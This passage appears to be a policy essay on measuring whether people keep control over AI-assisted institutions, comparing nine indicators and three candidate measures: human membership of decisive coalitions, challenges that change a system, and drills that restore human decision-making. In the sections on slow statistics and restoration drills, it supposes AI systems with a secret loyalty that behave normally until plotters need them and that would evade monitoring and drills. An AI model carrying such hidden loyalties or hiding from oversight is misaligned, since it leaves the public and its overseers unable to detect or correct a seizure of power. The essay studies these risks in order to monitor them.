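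Exclusive knowledge can be valuable even to someone who never attacks anything. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared that week as investors reacted to the warnings. Anyone who knew beforehand what the agencies would announce could have made a lot of money. There is no sign that anyone did, but a regulator would need a list of who knew in order to check.

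The companies could disclose more without helping attackers. They could say how many people have access, who approves it and when the restrictions will be reviewed. They could also write a dated record of the discovery and publish its *hash*, a short string computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word. When they later released the record, anyone could check that it matched the hash, and researchers could work out how long the knowledge had been secret, provided that the models hadn't broken the hash function.

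### Why slow statistics could miss a seizure of power

The Soviet plotters failed within three days, and a successful coup might not take much longer. The US government completed its list of 2025 AI uses in April 2026, and the best estimates of who owns AI chips are nearly a year old. Such data can reveal a loss of influence over several years but would come too late to warn of a coup. Hadshar thinks very fast AI progress could even make elections too infrequent to have much influence.

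More frequent publication would solve only part of the problem. In the example of the 200 people, one software update could take an agency from 90% to 99% automation and immediately cut the chance of a refusal from 33% to 4%. A system with a secret loyalty would presumably behave normally until the plotters needed it, so its error and override rates would look normal too. If the plot succeeded, the new rulers would control the statistical offices.

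Sudden changes therefore need to be reported when they happen. A developer could be required to tell an outside body within a day when someone gains access to an unrestricted model, and an army could be required to do the same when it removes the last human approval from a use of force. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but giving an executive more access isn't such an incident. The outside body would have to be independent of the developer and the army, and able to act on the reports. It would also have to guess which changes are dangerous, because there hasn't yet been an AI-enabled coup to learn the warning signs from.

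## Which measures serve both concerns

If some measures served both people who worry about injustice and people who worry about catastrophe, collecting the data would cost less and more people would have a reason to demand it. Otherwise the two groups could each build their own measures, because a measure that suits one concern may not suit the other. For example, timely reports about who can use an unrestricted AI model might warn of a coup, but they would reveal nothing about patients whose insurers wrongly refuse to pay. Those refusals can show up in annual appeal figures, which would come too late to warn of a coup.

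### Nine measures compared

The entries below are rough judgements. "Warning time" is how long before a serious loss of control the measure might show a change, if somebody publishes it promptly.

| Measure | Who gains and who loses | Resource or effect | Breakdown by affected group | Warning time | Information on reversibility | Ease of manipulation | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
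| AI Power Disparity Index | Both sides of each pair | Both | Poor: the whole public is one group | Years | Little | Moderate | None yet |
| Decisive coalitions | Members of the deciding body | Resource | None | Months to years | Some | Easy | Written rules only |
| Government registers | Agencies; rarely the people affected | Use | None | Often none | Little | Easy | Yes, with large gaps |
| Compute and market shares | Owners and users of chips | Resource | None | Months to years | Some | Hard | Estimates |
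| Appeals | The organisation and the person it refused | Effect | Possible but rare | Months | For single decisions | Easy | Partial |
| Labour share | Owners and workers | Resource | None in the headline figure | Years | None | Hard | Yes, quarterly |
| Political money | Donors and candidates | Resource | None | Weeks to months | None | Moderate | Yes, with gaps |
| Randomised trials of AI advisers | Whoever steers the adviser, and its users | Effect | Possible | Months | Little | Moderate | Occasional studies |
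| Internal models and automated force | The few with access, and everyone else | Resource | None | Days at best | Some | Easy | Almost none |

Several entries are open to dispute. A vote in a decisive coalition counts as a resource because the Cigna case suggests that a person can hold the right to decide without being able to use it. Appeals count as an effect because a reversal changes what somebody receives, though the reversal doesn't show what AI contributed to the original refusal.

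The labour share is hard to manipulate because no single company can move it much, and AI chips are hard to hide because they appear in both the seller's and the buyer's accounts. This does not make either measure a good guide to power.

The warning times are the most speculative entries. Large data centres take months or years to build, but plotters could misuse chips a company already has without changing its share of compute. For internal models, even a few days' warning depends on a duty to report that doesn't exist yet.

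Appeals and trials could show which groups are losing out, but they reveal little about whether a whole institution could change course. Measures of coalitions, compute and internal models are more useful for judging that, though none of them shows whether a particular group, such as disabled claimants, is affected differently from other people.

### Reasons to share measures

When an institution replaces people with AI, it can act without someone who could have objected. A benefits agency that replaces the staff who read claimants' letters removes people whom claimants might have persuaded, and a government that replaces soldiers removes people who might have refused to shoot. *Don't Tread on Me*, from the Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that AI is democratically legitimate only if its decisions stay under identifiable human authority and people can contest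 them. That condition applies equally to a refused benefit and a military order.

Present injustices might also accumulate into a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. On the *decisive* route, a very advanced AI system causes a sudden disaster. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

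In her example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have each done damage for years. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and markets crash. People no longer trust the media or their governments enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. On this account, a record of wrongful refusals is also evidence of how well a society would cope with a shock.

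Chin and colleagues likewise describe humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them sensible. They add that humanity has been resilient because its parts don't all fail in the same way. Employers that all screen applicants with the same model have lost some of that resilience.

Competition could spread such losses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work departs from the values of human-only teams. These teams may still win business if they are faster or more capable.

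Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. She answers the objection that small disruptions are too hard to track by arguing that the complexity is realistic and a reason to improve monitoring. That is fair as a research programme, but nobody yet knows whether wrongful refusals bring a society closer to collapse, or how many it would take.

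In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, surveillance provokes resistance, which provokes more surveillance. But resistance sometimes succeeds. Massachusetts, for example, banned some prior authorisation after collecting figures from insurers.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for measurement. Suppose AI systems take over 10% of people's remaining decisions each year, and people take back a share r of those they have lost. In the long run, people make

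r / (0.10 + r)

of all decisions. If r is 5%, they keep a third. If r is zero, they eventually keep none. Yet after five years the human share would be 63% in the first case and 59% in the second, which a noisy statistic could hardly tell apart. A separate count of decisions that people took back would show the difference much sooner.

### Reasons to keep them apart

A benefits system can treat people badly for decades without endangering the state, so evidence of injustice isn't necessarily evidence of approaching catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the influence people have now from the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. For example, two agencies might leave nearly every decision to AI, but only one has kept its trained staff. People seem to have similarly little influence in both now, but the agency that kept its staff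 has a much better chance of recovering control.

The two routes may also need different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI to prevent a sudden disaster, and a network of bodies in different sectors to track accumulating harm. Saeri and colleagues combined the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits into one risk, so their experts' ratings can't show whether the two would rise together.

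Measures of gradual change could still miss a military loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests tracking military systems over time to detect falling human influence, but warns that people may cede authority before anyone notices. Tracking might also miss a sudden seizure of control, which might leave no trend to detect.

Averages serve the other concern poorly because they can hide losses in a small group. Suppose 60% of claimants can get a wrong decision corrected. If that share rises to 64% among the 95% of claimants who speak the national language well and falls to 20% among everyone else, the average rises to about 62%, even though the smaller group has lost most of its protection. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their own score for human agency leaves open how influence is distributed among people.

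A shared measure also can't automatically treat a wider spread of power as an improvement. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons need rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once released. If a thousand groups gained the ability to shut down a power grid, power would be less concentrated, but nearly everyone would be less safe. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that too much centralisation is also dangerous, because one mistake at the centre can affect everyone.

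### Does catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics think talk of catastrophe helps the companies that build AI. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. A government that believed this might give them more power.

The ethics statement in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a related view, that the most urgent harms come from states and companies deliberately using AI for their own ends. This view counts extreme power concentration among the harms already happening. Its supporters therefore have more in common with people who fear a coup by an AI company's managers than with people who mainly fear AI systems acting on their own.

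*Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts arguments about AI risk, finds a similar overlap. Eight optimistic speakers argued that the danger is human misuse, not autonomous AI. Seven pessimistic speakers argued that concentrated AI power would let a few actors control whole populations. Both arguments are about what people do with AI, so a measure of who can stop those people could serve both sides.

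The research communities are further apart. AI safety grew out of philosophical work on existential risk, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of AI safety and AI ethics papers. It finds that ethics papers mostly discuss bias, fairness and social harm, and that only safety papers use terms for catastrophic risk.

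Some evidence suggests that one worry doesn't crowd out the other. In experiments with 10,800 people, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. These results don't settle how governments and foundations spend their money, and an auditor who spends a month on internal models still has less time for benefit refusals.

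In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited by how fast people and organisations change. They reject the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They want to reform institutions rather than protect them from change, and to make society more resilient, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

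If they are right about the pace, even statistics that are slow to appear could give useful warning, but the statistics could arrive too late if AI overcomes those obstacles quickly.

Kapoor and colleagues also give a reason not to maximise the number of decisions people make. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. A count of human decisions would treat every such car as a loss of control. Boudreaux, who helped design the coalition metrics, says in RAND's interview that his agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations. A useful measure therefore has to show whether people can still correct or replace a system, as well as how much they have delegated to it.

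### Candidate one: human composition of decisive coalitions

A benefits agency might start with a caseworker deciding each disability claim alone, then install an AI system that can refuse claims by itself and passes only the rest to a caseworker. For refusals, the decisive coalition changes from one person to one AI system. The count shows this loss of human control immediately, even if no one has appealed.

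A count of coalitions doesn't show whether claimants are worse off. They never had a vote, and the caseworkers may have refused just as many claims unfairly. The count can show an auditor where to look for injustice, but the auditor still has to read the files.

The count is also easy to game. Suppose a new law requires a person in every decisive coalition, and the agency hires one approver to confirm 600 refusals a day, which gives her 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. People now make up half of the coalition, up from none, but if she confirms every refusal, no claimant gets a different answer.

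This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart described in 1975 in the context of monetary policy. A statistic that was a good guide often stops being one when people have a reason to improve it. Before the legislation, a human name on a refusal was some evidence that a person had considered the claim, but now it is evidence that the agency wanted to comply.

Auditors could count only approvers who catch a reasonable share of planted errors. The agency might then train its approvers to recognise the planted files, so the auditors would have to keep changing them. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include coalition composition among their measures of AI risk. That would make the metric more useful but give more organisations a reason to game it.

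Publishing a measure can change what it measures, even if nobody games it. Jedlička compares published descriptions of society to a rumour that a bank is failing, which can cause the failure if customers believe it and withdraw their money. If a widely reported index indicated that people had lost control to AI, some might stop appealing decisions because they saw no point, and others might organise and win control back. Publishing what people succeeded in changing alongside what they lost would at least make them less likely to stop appealing.

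The count fails in a more dangerous way in a national security apparatus. Suppose three officers must approve any strike that an AI system proposes, and a president who plans to stay in office illegally replaces all three with loyal friends. The coalition is still three-quarters human, but the president now controls it. Auditors would need to count officers whom one person can replace overnight as a single vote, just as they would for AI agents that follow one person's instructions.

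Some military decisions also leave no time for human approval. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, so a required approver would either approve without real review or act too late to save the ship. For such systems, it makes more sense to count the people who decide when and where to switch them on.

### Candidate two: challenges that change the system

A successful appeal can leave the fault in place for everyone else. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not modern AI, to claim money back from people on benefits. It often averaged a person's yearly income across fortnights, which could produce debts the person didn't owe. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government department didn't appeal the ruling, but it kept using the method until November 2019. It eventually had to cancel or repay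 the debts of more than 400,000 people.

The share of people harmed by a fault who get a remedy is a better measure than a statistic on appeals, which would have counted Carney's ruling as a success. If a fault harms 5,000 claimants and 200 of them win appeals, the agency could pay only those 200, for a score of 4%, or correct the fault and reopen all 5,000 cases, for a score of 100%. The measure should also include the time between the first successful challenge and the correction, because Robodebt took more than two and a half years.

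The agency could raise its score by defining a fault so narrowly that it affected only the 200 winners. An independent reviewer should therefore decide which cases share a fault. The measure also misses faults that nobody challenges, so it should be paired with a review of randomly chosen decisions that people accepted.

This candidate measure works less well for intelligence services. People can't challenge surveillance they don't know about, and telling them might ruin a legitimate investigation. Lawyers with security clearance could challenge a random sample of cases on their behalf, then publish how many challenges succeeded and how many led to new rules, without describing the cases.

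For the army, the relevant challenges include court rulings against the government and soldiers' objections to unlawful orders. A single success rate for all challenges could be very misleading, because soldiers might win nine out of ten complaints about pay while nobody could contest an order to arrest legislators. After a seizure of power, the new rulers could keep the complaints office open to make themselves look lawful. This measure is therefore best for detecting a decline in accountability before a seizure, and only if it counts politically important challenges separately.

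### Candidate three: restoring human decision-making

An organisation's plan for working without AI is weak evidence that it could do so, and a drill is better evidence. Suppose the benefits agency has 20 caseworkers, who can each decide 50 claims a day with AI but only 10 without it. If the AI system failed, they could decide 200 of the 1,000 daily claims, or 20%. The agency would need 80 more caseworkers to keep up, and hiring and training them would add to the time needed to reverse the deployment.

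Repeating the drill each year would show whether that ability is disappearing. A fall from 60% to 40% and then 20% would be a warning even if claimants were happy and the AI system made few mistakes. Of the three candidates, this measure comes closest to addressing Sienicki and Sienicki's question of permanence. It would also measure one part of the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues want.

Caseworkers could do the drill on copies of old claims so that real claimants don't have to wait, and auditors could compare the results with decisions that experts had carefully checked. Surprise drills would stop managers from borrowing experienced staff for the day.

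But returning to human decisions restores control to the agency, not necessarily to claimants. If caseworkers apply the same unfair rules, the agency can get a perfect score on the drill while the injustice continues. To serve both concerns, the drill would also have to test whether staff can correct faults that claimants identify.

In security forces, the main question is who can order the return to human control. A general can show that his unit works without AI, but this is no safeguard if he is planning a coup. A more relevant drill would let a parliamentary committee or a court order a randomly chosen unit to switch off its AI systems. It would record how long the unit took and whose permission it needed.

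That power is dangerous, because an enemy who stole the committee's codes could disable the army, and plotters could use them to disarm the units that were still loyal. Requiring two independent bodies to agree would make theft harder but the response slower. Publishing each unit's result would also help an enemy, so most results would have to be shown only to a few elected representatives and auditors. Even a perfect drill couldn't rule out an AI system with a secret loyalty.

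Despite these problems, restoration is the most promising of the three measures for serving both concerns. A benefits agency and an army can both run drills, the results don't depend on anyone complaining, and the drills could reveal a decline years before an emergency.

### Who should collect the data

The organisations to be measured own most of the necessary data. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes independent oversight bodies that can subpoena documents and testimony. Kasirzadeh's network would have separate bodies for different sectors, which would share data to find risks to the whole system, as financial regulators do. A network is less likely to fail all at once, but it needs common definitions. Without them, one body might count a 48-second click as "human review" when another would not.

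The auditors need to be independent of governments as well as companies, because governments use these systems too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within. In August he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day of a weak jobs report. These dismissals show how easily a president can remove people who produce unwelcome figures, though they don't show that anyone falsified one. The legislature would be a safer employer for the auditors, especially if it appointed them for long fixed terms with support from more than one party.

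Several bodies can share control of the process. The benefits agency could record every decision in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Outside auditors could choose the sample, and claimants' organisations could help define what counts as an error. If two institutions had the right to publish the results, a government could not suppress them without silencing both.

When files are missing, auditors could publish the error rate as a range, as for denials that nobody appealed, and list first the figure that assumes the decision in every missing file was wrong. An agency with good records would then have a reason to hand them over.

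Some data could hurt the people they are meant to protect. Auditors need a list of which claimants are immigrants to check whether an agency treats them unfairly, but an enforcement agency could use that list to find people to deport. An independent statistical office could match the records and release only totals for large groups. Where people have good reason to distrust even that office, anonymous surveys through community groups would be less representative but much safer.
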